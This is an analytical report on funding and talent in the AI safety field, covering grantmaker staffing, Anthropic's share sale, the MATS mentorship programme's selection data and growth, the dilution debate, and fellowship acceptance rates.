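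All three were trying to persuade people to become grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that new money might take years to distribute, but it is not fully independent support, because Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and previously employed the review's author. Hazell had left Coefficient Giving by the time he wrote, though he was about to join another funder. His account is still persuasive, because admitting that a former employer turned away good proposals reflects badly on that employer, and closing the governance call was a visible sacrifice.

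The blogger Scott Alexander challenged the claim in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He named five established organisations, including MATS and the AI testing organisation METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to assess grants and distribute millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this worked, and that the SFF should stop if it didn't.

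Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or its use of extra money might be good but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. It might also have found a use for more money since its last grant, or be waiting for a renewal, and Coefficient Giving's staff hadn't had time to investigate. He also said that new hires on his team would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, whereas the SFF, as far as he knew, almost always responds to applications. His reply makes the staff shortage look narrower than the title of his post suggests. Giving more to a well-known organisation takes fairly little work, and Coefficient Giving sometimes declines because its standard is high. The case that it needs more staff is most convincing where it wants to create new organisations.

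Another commenter divided a projected 1,400 AI safety workers by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker. The real burden seemed even lighter, since many of those workers have jobs at companies or in government and need no grant. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the ratio should instead count people who could be doing safety work if someone funded them. The commenter was not convinced, because almost anyone might fit that description. Based on the ratio, 50 people should be able to handle funding today's workforce, but it is little help in estimating how many people it would take to find the next thousand workers, who are not yet counted.

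By the autumn of 2026, Coefficient Giving was granting money much faster. A typical grant needed approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and staff had shortened their investigations. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after his first conversation with the funder. Coefficient Giving also made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

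These four grants total at least $308 million, nearly a third of the $1 billion expected for the year if they all fall within it. Large grants therefore weaken Muehlhauser's prediction that money would sit unspent without more grantmakers. They also fit another prediction, that a funder with too few assessors will give more to people it already knows. Coefficient Giving had funded both Redwood and Epoch before. Funding them again may be an excellent use of money, but it does little for an unknown applicant whose proposal nobody has time to read. Mendel had reported that when his team tripled its grants in 2025, their value per dollar stayed about the same, but that was the team's own judgement, made before the much larger increase of 2026. Coefficient Giving still said that staff time was its main constraint.

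### Whether junior people should assess grants

Mendel wanted to hire three or four technical grantmakers at the end of 2025 and doubted he would find enough. The job requires someone who could succeed in research, and most people who could do that want to do research. Those who know the field well usually have jobs they like. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel his job a year earlier, it told him he was the only remaining candidate. In 2026 Muehlhauser extended the deadline for the spring round because too few people had applied.

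Scott Alexander asked Hazell why organisations couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted grantmaking jobs. Hazell replied that relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years' experience, were much scarcer, and that organisations were reluctant to hand large sums to newcomers. A manager can check a junior researcher's paper before publication, but it is harder to quickly check a judgement about an unfamiliar grantee. Muehlhauser partly disagreed. He had hired four people, including Hazell, during or soon after their studies, and said that all of them directed large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. He accepted that the number of junior hires depended on having experienced people to manage them. Hazell then clarified that he did not think grantmakers had to be senior.

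Critics worry that young governance grantmakers have little practical experience of political advocacy. Żurek raised this with a grantmaker, who replied that moving an impactful senior person into grantmaking usually means losing too much of their work elsewhere in the field. The grantmaker also thought that advocates learn little about which of their efforts work, because results come slowly and depend on many other things. Żurek noted that the grantmaker had entered the profession young, and so had a personal interest in the answer.

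The argument that grantmaking takes people away from other work is strong for those who would otherwise lead research or supervise newcomers. The argument about advocacy is weaker, because a former advocate may not know which campaign changed a law but will know how a legislature works and whom to ask about an applicant. A mixed team would get some of that knowledge without taking many people away from other work. For technical grantmaking, MATS offers fellows a place with Mendel's team, where they process applications and draft part of a future call for proposals. This lets Coefficient Giving see how candidates work before giving them a budget, though supervising them takes some of Mendel's time.

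### Regranting, fast grants and Lightcone Commons

Other funders use assessors who keep their main jobs. One commenter on Mendel's post, who criticised Coefficient Giving's technical knowledge, had suggested about ten people to the organisation. Many of them didn't want to leave research entirely but would have joined a regranting programme, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to distribute as they think best. Manifund works this way. It publishes its grants and can decide within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants with one member of staff. The average grant was about $26,000, compared with about $390,000 at the SFF and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving.

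BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. Also in 2026, Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF managers who had appealed for donations in 2023, announced Lightcone Commons. Its funders include Jaan Tallinn, the LTFF and Dustin Moskovitz, who is Coefficient Giving's main donor. It uses the SFF's assessment procedure but aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year. Applicants to its first round had until 23 August to apply and would hear the recommendations on 23 October. This two-month wait would be harder for someone whose fellowship had just ended than for an organisation.

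The LTFF was in what the bulletin calls a transitional period, and applicants could expect delays. Its $3 million and the money expected from Manifund, BlueDot and Lightcone Commons add up to about $33 million, less than 2% of the projected total for 2026. But individuals need small sums, and at the LTFF's old median of $25,000, $33 million would pay for about 1,300 grants. The bulletin lists only five full-time staff across the four funders, so they would have to rely heavily on part-time assessors to make that many grants.

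Spreading decisions among many people creates a risk that a regrantor acting alone will miss a weakness a second reader would notice, or will favour friends, which was already a complaint about busy LTFF managers. Publishing every grant lets outsiders spot bad decisions, but only after they are made. For grants of $26,000 the risk seems worth taking, because a long investigation could cost a sizeable fraction of the grant.

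### Anthropic's share sale and its staff

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. Many people in AI safety had expected a sale to bring a lot of money into the field, because some of the company's founders and staff have long been interested in charity.

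There seems to be no public total of what Anthropic's staff have given so far, to AI safety or to anything else, and the large figures are for pledges. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Anthropic also matches employees' donations by up to three to one. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on the share price. A one-dollar change in that price moves the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion, which is more than the growth in Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants between 2024 and 2026.

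It is even less certain how much of this would go to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy for all causes. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large the organisation would become, since the donors would be individuals making their own choices. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than its main backer.

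Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027. If AI safety funders hire at the rate Longview did, and find enough candidates they are willing to appoint, they could have two and a half times as many grantmakers when the co-founders' restrictions end as they had at the sale.

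## How the MATS mentorship programme grew

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley and London. Extra grant money can pay for more places, but each place also takes up part of a researcher's week. The programme grew from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to a planned 120 in summer 2026, and has moved to three cohorts a year. Its initials used to stand for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Ryan Kidd is one of its two executive directors.

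### From application to first job

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. A mentor, or a few mentors with a shared agenda, leads a "stream", and related streams form a "track" such as theory, policy or empirical research (experiments on existing AI models). People first apply to tracks, and those who pass the early rounds apply to particular streams. MATS's *Summer 2026*, a page for applicants, compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. MATS also checks references, and some streams set coding tests, work tests or interviews. Each stream then ranks the applicants it would take, and MATS makes offers from those rankings.

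The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between, but supervision varies a lot. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small group that works on the theory of neural networks, work in its Berkeley offices and sometimes get two or three hours a week. The "megastream" pools mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. Anthropic starts it with a session where dozens of researchers propose projects. Fellows try some of them for about a week and state their preferences, and from the second week they work under the researcher who proposed their project.

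MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress and help when a project gets stuck. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that the median mentor thought this help let them get 10% more done. Halfway through the programme, fellows submit a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium.

MATS offered summer 2026 fellows $15,000, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. It expected about 75% of them to continue into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, in which they work more independently but keep a mentor. According to its page for applicants, MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply for the extension. If both figures describe the same cohorts, nearly every fellow applies.

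The extension makes each cohort much more work for MATS than the 12-week main programme alone would. If MATS took 120 fellows three times a year and three quarters of them stayed on for 6 to 12 months, it would have between 135 and 270 people in the extension at any time, besides those in the main programme.

Some fellows go on to start their own organisations. By 2023, these included Apollo Research and Leap Labs. Such organisations can employ later fellows, so some graduates of the programme help the field take in more people.

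### Growth since 2021

MATS started in 2021 and ran its first full-scale cohort in summer 2022, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The most detailed source for later cohorts is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses, dated May 2026, of the programme's selection data. It has no named author and is not on MATS's own website, but whoever wrote it had access to the programme's application records and mentor evaluations.

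MATS's summaries sometimes contradict its tables. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes the share of applicants with doctorates as shrinking modestly, but the table shows it rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then dropping to 8% in summer 2026. The education levels for that last cohort add up to only 75%, so many answers are probably missing. The tables are still more reliable than the summaries, but they need checking too.

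| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | not given | 31 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 95 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 76 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 106 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 93 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 (planned) |

For the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, the last column gives the number of fellows whom mentors evaluated, which may be slightly below the number who took part. On these figures, the summer cohort grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2026, but by only 12% a year after 2024. The number of mentors grew much faster, from 7 in summer 2022 to 100 in summer 2026, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to barely more than one.

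Adding a third cohort let MATS grow without making each cohort bigger. MATS scheduled its first autumn programme for 28 September to 4 December 2026, with new tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. It also raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month, about twice the summer rate. MATS set the next cohort for 19 January to 10 April 2027. If the autumn cohort was as large as the summer one, MATS took in about 330 fellows in 2026, up from about 180 in 2025. McAleese estimated the entire technical field at 600 full-time equivalents in September 2025.

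### Kidd's growth rates

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reported that applications from mentors at MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from fellows by 1.8, but "deployed research talent" by only 1.25. Over three years, those rates would multiply mentor applications by almost 11, fellow applications by almost 6 and deployed researchers by about 2. Kidd concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraints on the field.

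Kidd was arguing that the field should value founders more, and he acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest and less evidence than he would have liked. He didn't say which years the rates covered or what counted as deployed. His rate of 1.25, or 25% growth a year, is close to the 21% that McAleese estimated for technical staff, but McAleese's estimate used Kidd's data, so the two aren't independent.

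Kidd's growth rate for fellows' applications looks high for recent years. Completed applications rose by 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025, and the following winter they were up 48% on a year earlier. Kidd may have included unfinished applications, or averaged over a longer period that began when few people had heard of MATS.

Applications also grow faster than the number of people applying, because someone who applies three times counts as three applications. About a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. Three rounds a year will give people more chances to reapply.

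Even if all three rates are right, they don't establish what is limiting deployment. A gap between applications and deployed researchers could come from too few training places, as Kidd thought, but it could equally come from too few jobs after training, or from more applicants who were unlikely to become good researchers. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how many rejected applicants a mentor would gladly have supervised.

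### Why MATS turned away most would-be mentors

MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. The field can still have the shortage of mentors it often complains of, because MATS may think that many of the researchers willing to mentor wouldn't do it well, and it may not have places for all those it thinks would.

For winter 2024–25, MATS expected to have about 80 places for fellows, but 87 prospective mentors applied, asking for 223 fellows between them. Even if every mentor had been excellent, MATS would have had to reject some or give them far fewer fellows than they wanted.

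MATS also considers quality when choosing mentors, and asks experts with different views of the field how valuable each proposed research direction is. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, it decided to set up an advisory board for these choices and to reduce the large share of interpretability projects. MATS can therefore turn down a good researcher because it already has enough people working on similar questions. There seems to be no public breakdown of how many mentors it rejected as unsuitable and how many for lack of room, so the 27% can't be read as the share who were good enough.

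MATS can have a surplus of volunteer mentors while other organisations lack supervisors, because mentoring takes an hour or two a week for three months, a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior staff. MATS should learn from the third cohort how many good mentors it has been turning away. If it can fill the extra places from its rejected applicants without fellows getting worse supervision, then the number of mentors was limited by places rather than by a lack of good applicants.

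### The summer 2026 selection

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first round open to everyone. For summer 2025, Kidd put the rate at 4.3% of people who submitted the first form, or about 7% of those who finished every stage.

For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers below.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
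| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A scoring system made the biggest cut, removing 1,187 people before any mentor was involved. Mentors then declined to rank another 615. Among the people whom streams ranked, 126 received offers and the other 63 went on a waiting list. Of those with offers, 107 had applied to the empirical track, though many of them had also applied to other tracks.

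MATS's own page for the cohort lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which is consistent with 126 offers, but it gives no total for applications. The unsigned analysis is inconsistent about how many people reached the final stage. It gives about 600 in its description of the process, 804 in its table and 1,064 in two later calculations. The figure of 600 may refer only to the empirical track, for which the table gives 638. Some people also got through by special routes, without a high enough score. The 1,064 has no obvious explanation. The numbers for offers and rankings stay the same throughout, so they are probably more reliable than the 804. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* adds that 108 people accepted their offers, so MATS must have filled the other 12 of its 120 planned places from the waiting list or by another route, or left them empty.

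The offer rate rose from 4.3% in summer 2025 to 5.7% in summer 2026, which may mean that MATS became slightly less selective or that interest had levelled off. If MATS accepted 7% of the 1,454 people who completed applications in summer 2025, it accepted about 100. If those 100 were 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first form, about 2,400 people submitted it, slightly more than the 2,203 who applied in summer 2026. The apparent jump in completed applications, from 1,454 to 2,210, could then come mostly from a change in what MATS counted as complete.

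### AI-assisted screening

Each MATS stream used to review its own applicants, and MATS added some central review for winter 2026. In summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applicants centrally for the first time, using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for much of the reading.

The LLM first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which removed about one applicant in ten. It also gave each stream advice on which applicants might suit it. In the next stage, it marked the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the marks into one score:

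Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based the technical skills mark 50% on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It multiplied the research skills mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and 0.60 if it was distant.

That multiplier can matter a great deal. Suppose two applicants both get 8 out of 10 for research skills, one in a directly relevant area and the other in a distant one. The first gets 4 points towards the total and the second gets 2.4, so the second would need a technical mark more than 4 points higher to make up the difference. The multiplier helps people who already work on language models and counts against, say, a strong biologist who wants to change fields.

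Applicants with low scores rarely went further, which saved mentors from considering more than a thousand people. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* tested the score by comparing pairs of applicants to the empirical track, one whom a stream had ranked and one whom no stream had ranked. The ranked applicant had the higher score in 82% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But this makes the score look better than it is, because people with low scores seldom had the chance to impress a mentor. Among those who reached the final stage, the figure was 68%.

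Mentors also wanted some applicants whose scores were too low to advance. MATS let 14 of them through because they had done well on a coding test, and streams ranked 5, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Another 14 applicants had failed the scoring stage but were in training with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows and runs his own selection process. Streams ranked 8 of them, mostly through that process. These groups are tiny, and someone had already seen promise in their members, but there may well have been others like them among the 1,187 applicants who stayed rejected.

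It is too early to know whether high scorers do better research. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, their scores had almost no relationship with their test results, but nearly all of them had high scores, which makes any relationship hard to detect. MATS had no mentor evaluations for the cohort it analysed because the programme had only just begun.

For earlier cohorts, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. Most of the variation came from things an application couldn't show, such as how well a fellow got on with the mentor and the project. An AI system that reads applications faster helps MATS handle more applicants, but finding out who is good still takes several weeks of supervision.

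### What alumni do afterwards

Early in 2026, MATS advertised that it had trained more than 450 researchers and that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety. It didn't explain in the advertisement how it arrived at the 80% or what it counted as working on AI safety. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, as many are still in the extension or looking for work. But this excludes the cohorts that graduated after the programme had grown, so the 80% is weak evidence that the field can absorb today's number of graduates.

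MATS surveyed its 450 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and roughly a quarter (123) replied. The respondents, like the former participants who praised AI Safety Camp, probably underrepresent people who left the field. Even if all 123 worked in AI safety, the share among all 450 alumni could be between 27% and 100%. MATS itself treats the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves.

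The survey's employment table needs even more caution. Across all cohorts, it lists about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and about 80% at leading AI companies. People on safety teams inside those companies could count in both groups, but the text beside the table gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more. The table may include past jobs or be based on a misread answer, so it shouldn't be used as a record of where alumni work.

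Publication records don't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found that 62% of participants whose last stage was the main summer 2024 programme had published at least one piece of research, compared with 94% of those whose last stage was the extension that followed. The extension gave people more time to finish a paper, but MATS also selected them for doing well, so it's impossible to say how much the extra months helped.

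The same problem affects the 80%, since MATS picks people who are already able and keen to work on AI safety. 32 alumni said MATS had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV and a reference help employers find good candidates, which is useful when hiring is slow. But they don't necessarily add a researcher to the field, since another candidate might otherwise have taken the job.

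The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a good comparison group because mentors thought well enough of them to rank them. In two or three years, MATS could compare their careers with those of the fellows ranked just above them. If most of the people on the waiting list are also working in AI safety by then, MATS's main contribution may be to vouch for fellows and speed up their careers.

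### The argument that growth dilutes the field

Dilution is the claimed fall in a field's average quality or shared understanding when it admits people faster than it can select and train them. Kidd mentions an influential memo from 2022, without naming it, that opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety for this reason. The argument needs four premises:

1. Faster recruitment brings in a larger share of people who have little ability or don't understand why the work matters.
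2. Selectors can't reliably keep these people out.
3. Those who get in lower the field's judgement through what they publish, whom they hire and which projects they treat as useful.
4. This loss is greater than the value of the extra work.

Kidd (2023) replied to such criticism in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. He accepted that the concerns were real and answered them mainly by pointing to how MATS selected participants. MATS required knowledge equivalent to an introductory course on AI safety and advertised mostly to people already interested in it. It also paid much less than an internship at a technology company, to put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI. MATS had recently begun to advertise more widely, on Twitter and on a popular YouTube channel. It expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat as a result, consistent with the first premise,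 but hadn't yet seen a large influx.

Critics also feared that MATS would train people who went on to make AI more powerful. Kidd answered that the median fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have worked in AI anyway. He guessed that one more median fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median researchers working on AI's capabilities, because most of those researchers did harmless work such as image generation. That comparison is too generous to MATS, because a former fellow who joins a leading AI company to improve its main model is not doing median capabilities research.

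To protect the quality of the field's thinking, MATS had fellows write a research plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. It also invited speakers with opposing views and told fellows to learn their mentors' views without simply adopting them. These measures address the complaint that fellows deferred too much, but do less about the complaint that the programme admitted people with naive views.

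Some of the safeguards have since weakened. Applicants for summer 2026 needed no experience in AI safety, although MATS still asks for strong motivation to contribute to it. Kidd wrote in 2025 that workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy had attracted less interest than the programme's seminars.

### Habryka and Kidd in late 2025

By then Kidd had become more dismissive of the worry about dilution, which he said he didn't really understand. He argued that funders and second-stage programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high, forums could moderate poor posts, and funders could slow growth if it went wrong. Most clever people didn't work on AI safety, he reasoned, so newcomers might even raise the field's average. If they lowered it, he expected the total impact to be greater all the same.

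Oliver Habryka, the former LTFF manager behind Lightcone Commons, disagreed in the comments under Kidd's post. He thought selectors couldn't just raise their standards, because people who wanted the field's money or jobs would respond by learning what selectors looked for and imitating it. As more people did this, selectors would learn less from a good application, reference or test result. Habryka compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, so the owners of good cars leave the market. He also pointed to elite universities, where he saw similar pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

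Kidd replied that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards, but said it might come later. A lack of complaints doesn't rule out imitation, though, and MATS's analysis records some cheating on its tests. In summer 2026, known cheats scored well on a test of research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), but streams rarely ranked them. This is mildly reassuring about mentors' judgement, but nobody can count the cheats who went unnoticed.

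Kidd and Habryka disagreed most sharply about the quality of the fellows. Kidd said that MATS's standard had risen with every cohort for four years. Habryka thought it very obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of a recent programme half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He thought recent participants might be better at machine learning but were worse contributors to the field. Kidd said that, in his experience, the claim about half the fellows was wrong.

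Kidd's first piece of evidence was that the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 4.3%. Habryka was right to reject it. Suppose MATS takes the best 33 of 100 applicants. If another 667 weak applicants apply and it takes the same 33 people, the rate falls from 33% to 4.3% but the fellows are no better. We would also expect many unsuitable applicants if Habryka's argument is correct.

Kidd also said that technical measures had consistently risen, including mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's later analysis gives mentors' ratings out of 10 for four cohorts.

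| Cohort | Average rating | Share of fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

The three cohorts before Winter 2026, which hadn't begun when Kidd wrote, show no steady rise. He may have been thinking of older cohorts as well, or of ratings for technical ability alone. The table doesn't show the decline Habryka described either. But each cohort has different mentors, and a mentor who wants a fast programmer will give a high rating to someone Habryka wouldn't want to hire. Habryka suspected this was why ratings had gone up, and asked whether Kidd had them broken down by mentor. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research well, and called this "a feature, not a bug".

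CodeSignal scores are even weaker evidence. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three cohorts the test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because nearly all fellows had already passed a high bar, which leaves little difference between them to measure. Still, if fellows' scores have no clear connection with their mentors' ratings, a rise in scores can't show that fellows got better at research.

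One detail in that analysis gives Habryka some support. In winter 2024–25 and summer 2025, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks from mentors for commitment to the programme's mission (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33). The link was weaker in winter 2026, at −0.14. It may come from how fellows were selected rather than from good programmers caring less about AI risk. Someone with a poor coding score probably got in only by being impressive in another way, so a trade-off would appear among fellows even if there were none among applicants. But if selection is the explanation, a programme that puts more weight on coding will admit fewer people whose main strength is commitment.

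Kidd conceded part of Habryka's case. MATS divides research talent into Connectors, who create research agendas; Iterators, who run experiments within them; and Amplifiers, who manage and multiply other people's work. Kidd said that MATS now mainly produced Iterators and that the share of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen, although their number had generally risen as cohorts grew. He would also bet that the average fellow spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about AI safety strategy, than three years earlier. He thought this change was good.

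The two men were therefore mostly measuring different things. Kidd is probably right that MATS finds people who are good at running experiments, and Habryka may well be right that a smaller share of them have thought hard about why the experiments matter. The scoring formula for summer 2026 is consistent with both views, because it has no term for understanding AI risk. MATS separately marked applicants' explanations of how their work would reduce risk, but those marks predicted mentors' choices only moderately well.

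They also disagreed about the value of the extra work, which the fourth premise depends on. Habryka doubted that the applied safety research that most newcomers do had made the world much safer, and he thought jobs at leading AI companies pushed researchers to play down the risks. If he is right, a large group of capable Iterators adds little, and a small loss of judgement matters a great deal. Kidd wanted more people working on safety at companies such as Anthropic. On that view, a fall in the average matters much less than the growth in the total.

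Better data could settle much of this. MATS could ask every cohort the same questions about why advanced AI might be dangerous, at the start and end of the programme, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which cohort wrote them. That would directly test Habryka's claim about half the fellows. Ratings from mentors who have taught in many cohorts would show whether the fellows had changed or only the mentors had. The existing ratings can't separate technical skill from understanding, because MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

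Kidd suggested a long-term comparison of several training programmes, including SPAR, which is part-time and remote. SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS, and Kidd would have bet that SPAR's participants had significantly less impact on average. Such a study would need to follow people for years and record their later work, including whether they moved into making AI more capable. It should also report the best few in each cohort as well as the median, since a programme can admit many ordinary researchers and still produce more outstanding ones than before.

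## Fellowship graduates and entry-level jobs

MATS is one of dozens of programmes that train newcomers. By one estimate, the number of technical graduates from these programmes in 2026 would be about twice the number of workers McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Many of those graduates would then look for a job.

### The range of programmes

An introductory course is the easiest way into the field. Transformer's article *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes BlueDot Impact's courses as beginner-friendly. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, BlueDot has trained over 7,000 people since 2022. That is a weak source, but even half as many people would supply a lot of applicants to the more selective programmes.

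SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) offers part-time, remote and unpaid work on a mentor's project. One applicant, who published a log of seven programme applications from 2025 and 2026, put SPAR's acceptance rate for autumn 2025 at about 18%, though it varied widely between projects. If this was the round of about 300 participants that Kidd mentioned, roughly 1,700 people applied.

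Full-time fellowships usually pay a stipend and are much harder to get into. Pivotal brings about 25 people to London for nine weeks. Every week, each fellow meets an outside mentor and gets help from a research manager. Strong projects can continue for up to six months, and in one recent cohort about 90% of extension applications succeeded. Seven cohorts had produced 129 alumni by spring 2026.

ERA runs a similar in-person fellowship for technical and governance research, with at least two cohorts in 2026. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a former Google software engineer and a journalist with a background in theoretical physics. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, runs fellowships in the UK and Washington. In 2026, the UK fellowship lasted from January to April (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026) and the Washington one from June to August (GovAI, *DC Summer Fellowship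 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship, which has tracks for experiments on AI models, for security and for building up the field. AI companies run fellowships too, including OpenAI's external fellowship for AI safety research (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026).

The available acceptance rates come from sources of very different quality.

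| Programme | Round | Places | Acceptance rate | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | about 300 | 18% | one applicant's report |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 120 | 5.7% | selection records |
| Pivotal | 2026 | about 25 | about 3% | the programme |
| ERA | 2025–26 | not given | about 1% | one successful applicant's recollection |

The main source for the field as a whole is Weronika Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. She found that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and she expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical programmes in 2026. She also identified 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guessed that a few hundred people, perhaps around 500, complete them each year.

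Żurek took these figures from her own unpublished research. She said it would appear soon, but there still seems to be no public version, so outsiders can't check which programmes she counted. MATS took about 330 people in 2026 and Pivotal takes about 25 at a time, so most of the 2,000 to 2,500 graduates must have come from elsewhere. Many may have come from large part-time programmes such as SPAR, where they would have spent only a few hours a week on research.

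### What a 3% acceptance rate means for an applicant

Żurek compares the most selective fellowships to elite American universities. Applicants to both usually apply to several places, so the acceptance rate at any one of them is much lower than the chance of getting in somewhere. Someone who makes five independent applications, each with a 3% chance, has a 14% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97⁵). The chance reaches 50% after 23 applications.

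In practice, one person's applications aren't independent, because they share much the same CV and references. Suppose that one applicant in ten has a 21% chance at every programme and the other nine each have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%, but after five applications a strong applicant has a 69% chance of at least one offer and a weak one has a 5% chance, for an overall average of 11%. Applicants can therefore learn little about their own prospects from the published rate unless they know which group they belong to.

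There are also fewer applicants than applications, because people apply more than once. If every programme accepted exactly 3%, filling 2,000 to 2,500 places would take between 67,000 and 83,000 applications. At five applications each, that would be 13,000 to 17,000 people, or about seven for each place. The actual number of people is probably lower, since SPAR and some other large programmes accept far more than 3%.

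Acceptance rates exclude people who never apply, some of whom face higher barriers than the rates suggest. A reader told Żurek that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to people elsewhere are for technical applicants. A governance researcher in Nairobi, for example, may have no suitable programme to apply to.

In the comments under Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a Pivotal staff member guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed largely constant for about two years because the number of places had grown along with interest. Pivotal itself had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025. The staff member also thought that the best applicants had become more exceptional but that the standard for the last person admitted was about the same.

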